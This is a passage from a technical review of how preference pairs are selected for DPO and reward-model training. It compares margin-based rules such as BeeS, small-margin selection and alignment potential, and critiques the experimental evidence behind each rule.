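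Selecting large margins has the opposite effect, which the paper calls parameter inflation. Suppose the true margin is 1 and the errors are the same, so the noisy margin is either 3 or −1. If a team keeps only pairs with a noisy margin above 2, it keeps only those with a positive error. Among these pairs, the better response wins 95% of the time instead of the correct 73%, and the model learns a margin of 3 instead of 1.

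If the kept labels never conflict, larger weights keep lowering the loss, so inflation has no natural limit. Deng and colleagues therefore consider regularization or early stopping necessary.

The argument shows that inflation works against shrinkage, but not that the two cancel. The size of each effect depends on the noise, the cut-off and the length of training. The example also requires the scorer and the labeller to make the same errors, which is realistic when one reward model both scores and labels the pairs. If people label the pairs and an unrelated reward model scores them, a high score is less informative about the error in the label.

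Shrinkage also matters more for DPO than for reward models, which can still rank responses correctly with smaller margins. In DPO, the margin determines how far the language model moves from its reference, so shrinkage makes the model change too little. This fits the HH-RLHF results, in which selection made the reward models more confident but no more accurate.

Su, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Reveal the Mystery of DPO*, argue that large margins also speed up DPO, provided that the language model's own probabilities show a large margin too. Their theorem bounds the size of the gradient during training. It restricts μ, the rate at which training samples these pairs relative to uniform sampling, to values between 0 and 1. But values in that range mean sampling large-margin pairs less often than uniform sampling would, which makes the bound worse, so the conclusion requires μ to be above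 1. Fast convergence is also weak evidence of good data, since DPO learns from the most negative margins about as quickly as from the most positive.

### The BeeS procedure

Because explicit and implicit margins barely correlate, Deng and colleagues combine both in a method called BeeS (Bayesian Aggregation for Preference data Selection):

1. Tune a small language model with DPO on 2,000 random pairs.
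2. Compute an explicit margin for every pair with a separate reward model, and an implicit margin with the small model.
3. Clip each margin to the limits L and U and rescale it to q, the rough probability that the label is correct. The researchers chose U so that only a few outliers exceeded it.
4. Combine the two probabilities with Bayes' rule: P = q₁q₂ / (q₁q₂ + (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂))
5. Keep the pairs with the highest P, with a cut-off strict enough to exclude negative margins.

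The formula in step 4 multiplies odds. With L at −2 and U at 6 for both scorers, a margin of 4 has odds of 3 to 1, and a tie has odds of 1 to 3.

| Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Combined odds | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.3 | 0.70 |
| 5 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 5.8 | 0 | 13 | 0.93 |

A pair with two fairly large margins ranks above a pair with one large margin and a tie, and a margin at the lower limit excludes a pair. Deng and colleagues say the method gives low priority to any pair with a low margin from either source. The last row is an exception, because a margin close to the upper limit can outweigh a tie.

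This form of Bayes' rule assumes that the scorers make independent errors. Treating the implicit margins of two similar Llama models as separate sources would therefore count nearly the same evidence twice.

### Two thousand pairs from three datasets

Deng and colleagues compared selection rules by training the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on 2,000 pairs in each run. For each kind of margin, they selected three sets of pairs: those with the most positive margins (after removing extreme outliers), those with margins within 1 point of zero, and those with the most negative margins. GPT-4 judged the results on 400 test prompts each for TL;DR and HH-RLHF, and on the 805 AlpacaEval questions for UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in percent.

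| Training pairs | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
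| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full set | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Near ties did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, though some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Pairs with the most negative margins did even worse, which suggests that many of them are mislabeled.

The pairs with the most positive margins were less consistent, clearly beating random pairs in four of six comparisons. On HH-RLHF, the pairs with the highest Skywork reward margins scored two points below random pairs, which is within sampling error but well short of the gains elsewhere. The pairs with the most negative Skywork margins reached 69.8%, compared with 32.0% for those with the most negative implicit margins. On HH-RLHF, a very negative Skywork margin is therefore a much weaker sign of a wrong label than a very negative implicit margin.

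On TL;DR, implicit margins failed instead. Selecting the pairs with the most positive implicit margins did 16 points worse than selecting at random and 12 points worse than selecting near ties. BeeS was the only rule that worked well on all three datasets, and on TL;DR it beat the better of the two single-margin rules by 17 points.

On TL;DR, training on random pairs also beat training on the full set, by almost 10 points, so some of BeeS's 46-point advantage over the full set may come from using fewer pairs. On HH-RLHF, the full set did slightly better than BeeS, but it contained more than 40 times as many pairs.

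Results with a third score show that a large margin is useful only if the score measures preference. This score compares how predictable a response is with and without its prompt. When Deng and colleagues selected the pairs in which it most favored the chosen response, the win rate dropped to 1.8% on TL;DR and 11.3% on HH-RLHF.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, offer a possible explanation for why implicit margins work well on UltraFeedback. They estimated the influence of each of 5,000 pairs by comparing its DPO gradient with the average gradient on separate validation pairs. Training on a pair with high influence should reduce the validation loss. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, influence correlated with the implicit margin at 0.67. Further DPO on the third of pairs with the lowest influence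 increased the loss on test pairs, although the middle third gave better results than the top third. Computing influence for the 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on one GPU, so the implicit margin, which needs only forward passes, is a practical substitute.

### A tenth of UltraFeedback

The best-known results for BeeS come from selecting 6,000 of about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. Deng and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models with DPO. The Base model had only been instruction-tuned on public data, while the Instruct model was Meta's finished assistant. They used two versions of UltraFeedback, one with the original responses and one with new responses from the Instruct model, which are on-policy only for that model. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

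| Training pairs | Original responses, Base | Original responses, Instruct | New responses, Base | New responses, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 22.9 | 9.6 | 22.9 |
| 6,000 random | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
| 6,000 by explicit margin | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| 6,000 by implicit margin | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| 6,000 by BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| Full set | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

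All three margin rules beat the random control by 2 to 10 points in every column. The full set also beat the random control in every column, so BeeS's success here cannot come from training on fewer pairs.

The advantage of BeeS over the full set is smaller, between 1.4 and 4.1 points. Deng and colleagues report it as around 4 points, which is true of the raw win rates but not of three of the four length-controlled ones. With 805 questions, a single win rate has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. They did not repeat their training runs, so the variation between runs is unknown. The results support the claim that a tenth of the pairs can match the full set in this setting, but the evidence that it does better is weaker.

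BeeS also beats the better of the two single margins by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. Its practical benefit is that a team doesn't need to know in advance which margin will work. Implicit margins were better for the original responses, and explicit margins were better for the new ones.

The same approach worked with other models, although the gains varied. Compared with training on the full set, selecting 6,000 pairs raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.0 points for Mistral 7B and 6.5 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, but only 0.2 points for Qwen 2.5 14B. This comparison did not include randomly selected pairs as a control. The selected pairs also outperformed the full set with training methods related to DPO, by more than 12 points for one of them.

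*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports a very different result when keeping the same share of pairs. The researchers scored responses against checklists of requirements drawn from the prompt and kept the pairs with the largest score differences. Performance on two instruction-following tests fell sharply when they discarded 90% of the pairs. They conclude that some harder pairs are worth keeping. However, both of the rankings they compared used score differences, so the drop could also come from having too few pairs.

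### Iterative DPO

In iterative DPO, the model generates new responses in every round and trains on them. Deng and colleagues ran three rounds with 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts each. The model generated five responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest reward-model scores formed a pair, which already favors large explicit margins. The standard version trained on all 20,000 pairs, and a second version trained on 5,000 selected by BeeS with an implicit scorer from the first round.

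| Round | Base, all pairs | Base, BeeS | Instruct, all pairs | Instruct, BeeS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.6 | 16.4 | 40.5 | 42.2 |
| 2 | 23.1 | 23.8 | 42.5 | 46.4 |
| 3 | 29.0 | 32.3 | 44.5 | 48.5 |

These are again length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. After three rounds, selection was ahead by 3.3 points for the Base model and 4.0 for the Instruct model, with slightly shorter answers. The Instruct model's raw win rate rose less, from 53.1% to 55.0%. (The paper's introduction swaps the raw and length-controlled figures for this model.)

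Deng and colleagues attribute the gain to removing ambiguous pairs, which often came from poor prompts. But they did not compare against training on 5,000 random pairs per round, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from choosing the right pairs and how much from training on fewer.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) does include a random control in a similar setting. In each round, the model generates several responses to a prompt, and a selector picks pairs for a judge to label. The selector's last step takes the pairs with the largest absolute implicit margins. As the title indicates, random selection was a strong competitor. This does not directly contradict the BeeS results, because the selector chooses pairs before they are labeled. It can find pairs with large margins, but it cannot remove those where the judge prefers the response with the lower implicit reward.

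## Keeping the pairs with small margins, and why findings conflict

Some researchers recommend the opposite, keeping the pairs with the smallest margins, because a model learns little from pairs it already ranks with confidence. Two studies report that such pairs beat randomly chosen ones, which seems to contradict the poor results of near ties in the experiments above. Much of the conflict arises because the studies ranked different margins, and because some ranked them by signed values and others by absolute values.

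### The argument for near ties

A near tie has a weight of about one half in the gradient, while a pair at a margin of 4 has a weight of 0.018. Qi and colleagues add an argument from information theory. If a model gives the chosen response a probability p of being preferred, its uncertainty about the pair is the entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of the label is 1 bit for an exact tie and only 0.13 bits at a margin of 4. Labeling a near tie therefore adds information that the model lacks, while labeling a pair at a margin of 4 usually confirms the model's prediction.

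However, entropy is equally high when the model hasn't learned what people prefer and when people have no clear preference. If people split evenly between two responses, 0.5 is the correct probability, and another label cannot improve it.

The gradient argument is also incomplete. The gradient of the loss is the pair's weight multiplied by the gradient of the margin, which varies from pair to pair. In DPO, if two responses begin with the same 50 tokens, those tokens cancel out of the margin and add nothing to its gradient. A pair of nearly identical responses can therefore have a high weight but barely change the model. The weight also depends on the model being trained, whereas Qi and colleagues took their margins from a different model.

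### Choosing pairs for a judge to label

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, tested small margins in iterative DPO, where a judge labels new pairs in each round. They first tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The model then generated eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, and they used implicit margins to choose which pairs to label. The judge was PairRM, a reward model used in place of human annotators.

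Eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs. In one experiment, the researchers took the pair with the smallest or largest margin for each prompt. In another, they took one arbitrary pair per prompt and kept the prompts whose pairs had the smallest or largest margins. Before labelling, neither response has been marked as chosen, so these margins have no sign and the smallest are those closest to zero.

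In both experiments, the pairs with the smallest margins produced better models than random pairs, and those with the largest margins produced worse ones. Of the 20,000 pairs, adding the 5,000 with the largest margins to the other 15,000 lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, while adding the 5,000 with the smallest margins to the other 15,000 raised it.

This is consistent with the success of large positive margins. Among the pairs with the largest margins, PairRM ranked the response with the higher implicit reward above the other only 61% to 63% of the time, so more than a third of those pairs had large negative margins after PairRM labelled them. For the pairs with the smallest margins, the two rankings matched 54% to 55% of the time, close to chance.

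Small margins also worked when Yang and colleagues ran three rounds with 5,000 labelled pairs each. The model trained on the smallest margins improved in every round, while the model trained on random pairs got worse by the end. Labelling more pairs in early rounds and fewer in later ones gave a win rate of 13.5%, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 13.1% for equal rounds and 12.0% for the reverse. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

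The choice of judge probably favored near ties. PairRM always gives the same verdict on the same pair, so its labels contain no random errors, and it was also one of the two judges of the final models. A person's label is much less reliable when the two responses are nearly equal in quality. People may also take longer to label these pairs, and the researchers acknowledge that they assumed every label costs the same.

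### The lowest tenth by implicit margin

Qi and colleagues applied a similar idea to pairs that already had labels. They kept the 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit margins from each of four collections: SHP (385,000 pairs), the Skywork 80K set (77,000), UltraFeedback (61,000) and a public mixture from the RLHFlow project (100,000).

For reward modeling, they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with the Bradley-Terry loss and tested it on RewardBench. For DPO, they trained Tulu 3, an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and measured its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. All figures are percentages.

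| Collection | Reward model, lowest 10% | Reward model, random 10% | Reward model, full set | DPO, lowest 10% | DPO, random 10% | DPO, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The reward models trained on the lowest tenth beat those trained on random pairs on all four collections, by 1.3 to 4.0 points. They beat those trained on the full set only on SHP, by 0.5 points. With 2,985 test prompts, each score has a sampling error of about 0.8 points. The only clear difference from training on the full set is therefore the 2.2-point loss on Skywork, which came from reasoning prompts.

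The paper states that the selected subset beat the full set in over 67.5% of cases. In its table of reward-model results, the subset is ahead in 11 of 20 comparisons (55%), which cover four groups of prompts and a total for each collection. The paper describes the totals as averages, but they are not the plain averages of the four group scores. With plain averages, the subset would also beat the full set on UltraFeedback and RLHFlow, and it would still beat random selection on every collection.

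The four DPO gains over random selection range from 0.9 to 1.3 points. Each is within the sampling error of about 1.4 points, but all are positive, and so are the differences in raw win rate. On Skywork, random pairs also beat the full set, so part of the subset's 2.4-point lead over the full set may come from using fewer pairs.

Two further checks used reward models trained on the Skywork set. In the first, margins from two other pairs of scoring models gave totals of 74.9% and 75.0%, about a point lower than the original scorer. In the second, keeping the tenth of pairs with the longest responses gave 73.0%, so a preference for long responses could explain about a quarter of the gain over random selection. In a separate timing test, scoring, selection and DPO on the Skywork subset took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for DPO on the full set. Scoring therefore took up much of the time that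 training on 90% less data would save.

### Near ties and negative margins

Qi and colleagues describe the pairs they keep as boundary cases, but they rank margins by signed value, so pairs with negative margins come first. If more than a tenth of a collection has negative margins, the lowest tenth contains only such pairs. The larger the share of negative margins in the collection, the fewer pairs in the lowest tenth are likely to be near ties.

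The paper does not report this share, but other measurements suggest it is well above a tenth. In the ten-model study, mean margins were negative for about a quarter of HH-RLHF. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the implicit margins had the wrong sign for well over a third of pairs.

The length of the responses in the selected pairs also suggests strongly negative margins. An implicit margin adds up differences over tokens, so other things being equal, near ties should tend to have short responses. But in the Skywork subset, the chosen responses averaged 2,198 tokens, compared with 2,057 in the full collection, and the rejected ones were also longer than average.

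The theory behind the method covers only margins of zero or more, and Qi and colleagues call negative margins undesirable because they indicate an inverted preference. The two arguments for small margins also conflict below zero. As the margin falls from zero to −4, a pair's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.98, but its entropy drops to 0.13 bits, the same as at a margin of 4. Ranking pairs by signed margin, lowest first, gives the same order as ranking them by weight, so a pair at −4 comes ahead of every near tie.

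These experiments are therefore mostly evidence about negative margins. They conflict with the results of Deng and colleagues, who also ranked implicit margins by signed value and found that pairs with the most negative margins were harmful in DPO.

### When a negative margin indicates a wrong label

A negative margin means that the scorer and the label disagree, and either could be wrong. Training on the pair is harmful if the label is wrong, but if the scorer is wrong, the pair may teach a preference that the scorer, and perhaps the model in training, has not learned.

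Deng and colleagues tuned their scorer on a sample of the collection they were pruning. A strongly negative margin therefore shows that a label contradicts the collection's general pattern, which is good evidence of an error. Qi and colleagues used a ready-made scorer for all their collections, so a negative margin may only show that a collection reflects different preferences from those the scorer learned.

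Implicit margins are also unreliable on unfamiliar data. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that implicit rewards generalize worse than reward models with a dedicated scoring layer, especially on data unlike the training data. A ready-made scorer will therefore make more mistakes, and more of its negative margins will belong to correctly labelled pairs.

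The test scores support this explanation. Reward models trained mostly on wrong labels should rank fewer than half of the test pairs correctly, as happened with the lowest fifth of HH-RLHF in the ten-model study. Qi and colleagues' reward models all scored above 70%, so most of the labels they trained on must have been right. Even on HH-RLHF, training on the lowest tenth gave a score of 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for a random tenth and 71.1% for the full set.

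The same rule can therefore select useful corrections with one scorer and labelling errors with another. A team could check which it has by having a strong judge relabel a few hundred of the selected pairs before training. Ranking the same pairs by absolute margin would also show whether near ties are useful, but Qi and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The quality of the collection also matters, because when few labels are wrong, a negative margin is more likely to be the scorer's mistake. For reward models, the largest gain over random selection came on the Skywork set, which its developers had already filtered. But UltraFeedback came second without similar filtering, and four collections are too few to establish a pattern. Wrong labels may not be the only problem. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the harm from very difficult examples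 to the model's limited capacity.

### Near ties in explicit scores

Pairs with small explicit margins have given worse results than pairs with small implicit ones. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used the quality ratings that come with UltraFeedback, so they didn't need to score the pairs themselves. They divided the dataset into three groups by the difference in rating, drew 5,000 random pairs from each, and trained a Llama 3 model on each sample with DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell steadily from the group with the largest differences to the group with the smallest.

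Discarding near ties can remove much of the data, since about half of the UltraFeedback pairs have a rating difference below 1. Pang and colleagues therefore kept them but trained on them differently. They ran DPO on the pairs with larger differences, from easiest to hardest, and then switched to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 pairs with a difference below 0.5. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the chosen response and ignores the rejected one. The combination beat plain DPO on three tests judged by language models.

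This works because a response can be an excellent example even if the alternative is almost as good. It also avoids a weakness of DPO, which can lower the probability of both responses when they are very similar. But it does not help with reward models, which need the comparison itself.

### Easy and hard examples in small and large collections

An older result from image classification suggests that the right choice depends on how much data is available. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a perceptron, a simple classifier that outputs the sign of a weighted sum. A "teacher" perceptron labels random inputs, and a briefly trained "probe" perceptron gives each example a margin. A new perceptron then trains on the examples with the smallest or largest margins.

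When the collection has many examples per parameter, keeping those with the smallest margins works much better than pruning at random. When it has few, keeping the smallest margins is worse than random pruning, and it is better to keep the largest. Hard examples show exactly where the boundary between the two classes lies, but that is of little use until easy examples have shown roughly where it is. Sorscher and colleagues saw the same reversal when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

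Reward modeling closely parallels the perceptron. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the reward margin is a weighted sum of the differences between two responses' features, and its sign gives the predicted preference. However, the perceptron teacher's labels are always correct, even right next to the boundary. PairRM's labels were equally consistent in Yang and colleagues' experiments, but human labels are least reliable near the boundary.

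The theory does fit one disagreement. An earlier active-learning study by Muldrew and colleagues favored large margins, which Yang and colleagues attribute to its starting from an untuned model with very few labels. But the theory does not explain the pattern in Qi and colleagues' results. If plentiful data were the reason for their success, the gain over random selection should have been greatest on SHP, which has at least five times as many pairs as Skywork or UltraFeedback. The reward models gained 1.7 points on SHP, less than on either of the other two.

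### Alignment potential

Huang and colleagues begin by observing that choosing pairs with large explicit margins and choosing those with small implicit margins have both worked in experiments, even though the two rules often favor different pairs. The pair about Tabasco sauce has an explicit margin of 6.9 and an implicit margin of 6.3, so the explicit-margin rule would keep it and the implicit-margin rule would drop it. The pair about the sentence game has small margins of both kinds, so the decisions are reversed.

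Huang and colleagues argue that neither pair is worth keeping. In a perfectly trained model the two margins would be equal, and in both pairs they are already close, so there is little left to learn. Their score, called alignment potential, measures how much remains:

alignment potential = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|

The Tabasco pair gets 0.6. A pair scores high if the difference between the responses is large according to a reward model but almost zero according to the language model.

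The absolute values protect against wrong labels. For the question about Zulu soldiers, subtracting the margins of 6.2 and −5.5 with their signs gives 11.7, nearly seven times the average for the dataset, so a mislabelled pair would look very valuable. Alignment potential subtracts their absolute values and gives 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. When the researchers sampled 1,000 pairs from the top tenth under each formula, GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often for the pairs chosen by alignment potential.

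Because the two margins have different scales, Huang and colleagues divide each by its standard deviation and multiply the implicit term by a constant α. Setting α to zero gives the same selection as choosing the largest explicit margins, and a very large α gives the same selection as choosing the smallest absolute implicit margins. They used values of α between 0.5 and 5, depending on the experiment. A team has to tune α, which selection by a single margin doesn't require.

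The main comparison used SimPO to train models on 40% of about 60,000 pairs of on-policy responses to UltraFeedback prompts. Selecting that 40% by alignment potential rather than at random raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for a Llama model and 6.2 points for a Gemma model. The gains on Arena-Hard were 4.7 and 7.1 points. Alignment potential also beat selecting by either margin alone, and did so again when the Gemma model was trained with DPO and when a different reward model labelled the pairs for the Llama model. None of these experiments trained a reward model on the selected pairs.

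The score also helped to filter prompts written by the language models themselves. Huang and colleagues started with 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and added 10,000 selected pairs built on rewritten prompts. Selecting these pairs by alignment potential gave length-controlled win rates 0.1 to 2.9 points higher than selecting them by explicit margin. They did not include a random selection of the rewritten prompts, so the benefit of selection itself is less clear.

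### The faster-convergence theorem

Huang and colleagues also prove that DPO can converge in fewer than half as many steps if each step uses the pair with the largest gap between its explicit and implicit margins. For simplicity, suppose one prompt has n possible responses and the model has a separate parameter for each.

Let ξ be a response's implicit reward minus its true reward. Training is complete when ξ is the same for every response, so its variance V measures the remaining error. With the best learning rate, a step on two responses moves both ξ values to their midpoint. This lowers V by the squared difference between the two values divided by 2n, where n is the number of responses.

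For a random pair, the squared difference averages 2V, so each step multiplies the expected error by 1 − 1/n. For the pair with the largest gap, the squared difference is at least 4V, so each step multiplies the error by at most 1 − 2/n. With ten responses, reducing V to a hundredth of its starting value takes about 44 steps with random pairs but at most 21 with the largest-gap pairs. In simulations with a fixed learning rate, random selection needed about six times as many steps as choosing the largest gap.

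The theorem is weak support for pruning a real collection. It assumes that pairs are chosen again after every training step, while pruning happens once, before training. It also assumes that the true rewards are known, so no pairs are mislabelled. And the gap it uses is 11.7 for the Zulu pair, the value that alignment potential was designed to avoid.

BeeS, the method of Deng and colleagues, favors large implicit margins, whereas alignment potential penalizes them. This apparent contradiction arises because the margins come from different models. BeeS takes its margin from a model that has finished DPO training and uses it as a second check on the label. In alignment potential, the margin comes from the model about to be trained and measures what that model can already distinguish.

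### Difficulty measured with an oracle

A flawed scorer can make almost any selection rule look good or bad. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026) removes this problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. It compares easy pairs, which have large oracle margins, with hard pairs, which have small ones, for reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning.

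Easy pairs consistently gave better results, especially with small base models, even with noise added to the reward estimates. Training on only the easiest 20% often matched or beat training on the full set. This is the most direct evidence for using pairs with large explicit margins in reward modeling, because the study varied difficulty for all three kinds of training.

Pairs with small implicit margins could still be useful despite this result. Wibisono and colleagues measured how different the responses are according to the oracle, while Yang and colleagues measured how well a language model could tell them apart. A model can barely distinguish some pairs that have a large true margin, and alignment potential is designed to find such pairs.

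### Six pairs under five rules

This example shows how much the rules differ. The pairs are invented except for pair D, the question about Zulu soldiers, and all the margins are on a common scale. BeeS here clips both margins to the range −8 to 8.

| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Alignment potential | BeeS probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 0.76 |
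| C | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.53 |
| D | 6.2 | −5.5 | 0.7 | 0.59 |
| E | 0.5 | 3 | −2.5 | 0.71 |
| F | −2 | −3 | −1.0 | 0.21 |

Suppose a team wants to keep two of the six pairs.

| Rule | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Largest explicit margin | D and A |
| Smallest signed implicit margin | D and F |
| Smallest absolute implicit margin | C and B |
| Highest alignment potential | B and D |
| Highest BeeS probability | A and B |

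The two ways of ranking implicit margins select no pair in common. Signed ranking keeps the mislabelled pair and another whose label both scorers contradict. Absolute ranking keeps B and C, which are both near ties by implicit margin. Only the explicit margin shows that B is a clear preference and C is not.

Alignment potential ranks B first but still keeps D, because the other four pairs score lower. In a large collection, where D would be below average, a strict cut-off would remove it. BeeS ranks D fourth, and the lower limit of −2 that Deng and colleagues used would exclude it. A team could also drop every pair whose explicit and implicit margins have opposite signs, which would remove D under any of the rules. But this would also discard correctly labelled pairs that the language model still ranks in the wrong order.

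## When a margin is too large

Even when the label is correct, the pair with the largest margin may not be the most useful. A model soon ranks such a pair confidently, so the pair's weight in the gradient falls towards zero. The rejected response may be so poor that the model learns nothing about subtle differences in quality. The margin may also come from differences in length or style that have little to do with the prompt.

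These problems matter most when a team generates many responses to each prompt, because the team can then choose how large the margin will be. Two hundred responses form 19,900 pairs, and the team usually needs only one.

### Picking one pair from many responses

The usual way to build a preference pair is to sample about five responses from the model in training, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that sampling more responses doesn't reliably help, even though the best of 200 is better than the best of five. They trained two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models and two 7-billion-parameter Mistral models with DPO on UltraFeedback prompts. For the Llama Instruct model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 responses per prompt, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with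 60 and 42.0% with 400.

To find better pairs, they generated 200 responses to each prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. They then took the response closest to each of seven positions: the lowest score, μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ, μ + 2σ and the highest score. They trained all four models on each of the 21 possible pairings of these positions, which produced 84 trained models.

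The best results came from pairing a chosen response at μ + 2σ, or the highest-scoring one, with a rejected response at μ − 2σ. Another experiment, on the Llama Instruct model with 400 responses per prompt, gave these length-controlled win rates, in percent.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| μ − 2σ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| μ − σ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
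| μ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| μ + σ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| μ + 2σ | 28.4 | – |

Small margins did badly, and the pairing with the smallest margin reached only 28.4%, not far above the 23.8% of the model before DPO. The lowest-scoring response was also a poor choice, and replacing it with one at μ − 2σ added at least 7 points.

The evidence for μ − 2σ in particular is weaker. When the chosen response has the highest score, raising the rejected response from μ − 2σ to the mean lowers performance by less than a point, which is within the sampling error. The safer conclusion is that the rejected response should score above the very bottom but not close to the chosen one, since a wide range in between works about equally well.

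Xiao and colleagues' recommended recipe also suggests that a wide range of margins can work. They choose the highest-scoring of all the responses and reject the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They treat the rejected response as a substitute for one at μ − 2σ, but if scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five lies at μ − 1.16σ on average, which is closer to μ − σ. All four models still improved as the number of responses grew from 5 to 100, and only the Llama Instruct model then got slightly worse at 200.

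The gains require generating far more responses, though. With 400 responses per prompt and a rejected response at μ − 2σ, the Llama Instruct model scored about 4 points higher than with the usual method and five responses, but this took 80 times as much generation.

### An example with twenty responses

Suppose a reward model scores twenty responses to a prompt asking how to remove limescale from a kettle, and the scores are 4, 6, 8, two 9s, four 10s, nine 11s, 12 and 13. Their mean is 10 and their standard deviation is 2. The response that scored 13 is the chosen one.

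| Rejected response | Position | Score | Margin | Main difference from the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after half a sentence | Lowest score | 4 | 9 | It isn't an answer |
| Recommends bleach | μ − 2σ | 6 | 7 | The method is wrong and unsafe |
| Forgets to mention rinsing | μ | 10 | 3 | A step is missing |
| Correct but slightly wordy | μ + σ | 12 | 1 | The style is different |

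The usual method picks the unfinished sentence as the rejected response. The model rarely stops mid-sentence, so learning to avoid this hardly changes its answers. Xiao and colleagues' rule instead picks the response about bleach, which contains a mistake worth correcting. The wordy response scores almost as high as the top one, and the reward model could easily have ranked it first.

Taking the lowest-scoring of five random responses reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The unfinished sentence is among the five in a quarter of draws, and it is always chosen when it appears.

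The real lowest-scoring responses may be defective in a similar way. Under a normal distribution, the lowest of 200 scores is at about μ − 2.75σ, less than one standard deviation below μ − 2σ. Yet moving from μ − 2σ to the lowest score reduced the Llama Instruct model's result by 5 points, which suggests that the responses at the very bottom are qualitatively different. However, real scores are often skewed, so the lowest may be further from the mean.

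### Saturation and the choice of β

Xiao and colleagues also argue that with many responses the loss is almost zero and little is left to learn, because the gap between the highest and lowest of n reward model scores grows roughly as 2σ√(2 log n). But their argument puts these scores into the DPO loss, which actually depends on the implicit margin, and this margin is zero for every pair at the start of training.

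A large explicit margin can weaken the gradient only after the model has learned to tell the two responses apart. The model probably learns this quickly when the rejected response is obviously bad. The training curves fit this account. Of six sets of pairs, the set that paired the highest-reward response with the lowest reached the lowest loss but did not produce the best model.

How soon the gradient vanishes also depends on β, which multiplies the implicit margin. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this for SimPO. If the average log-probability per token is 0.5 higher for the chosen response than for the rejected one, the pair's weight is 0.08 when β is 5 and 0.007 when β is 10. A larger β therefore filters out pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, and gives more weight to those it ranks incorrectly.

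Fan and colleagues also reproduce win rates from an earlier DPO experiment, in percent:

| Training pairs | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward gap | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| Large reward gap | 7 | 28 | 31 |

At β = 0.1, pairs with large gaps look nearly useless, but at β = 0.5 they are almost as good as pairs with small gaps. Comparing margins at a single β can therefore be misleading. Xiao and colleagues used a β of 0.01 for three of their models and 0.1 for the fourth, so the lowest-scoring responses might have done less harm at a higher β.

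Mixing margins within each training batch may also help. *RMO* (Ru, Huang and Zhang, 2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on HH-RLHF with DPO. Batches that combined large and small margins gave a steadier loss and a better model than batches with similar margins.

### The quality of the chosen response

A margin can be large because the chosen response is excellent or because the rejected one is terrible. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) separated these causes. They used a Skywork reward model to rank five responses to each prompt, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings of these responses.

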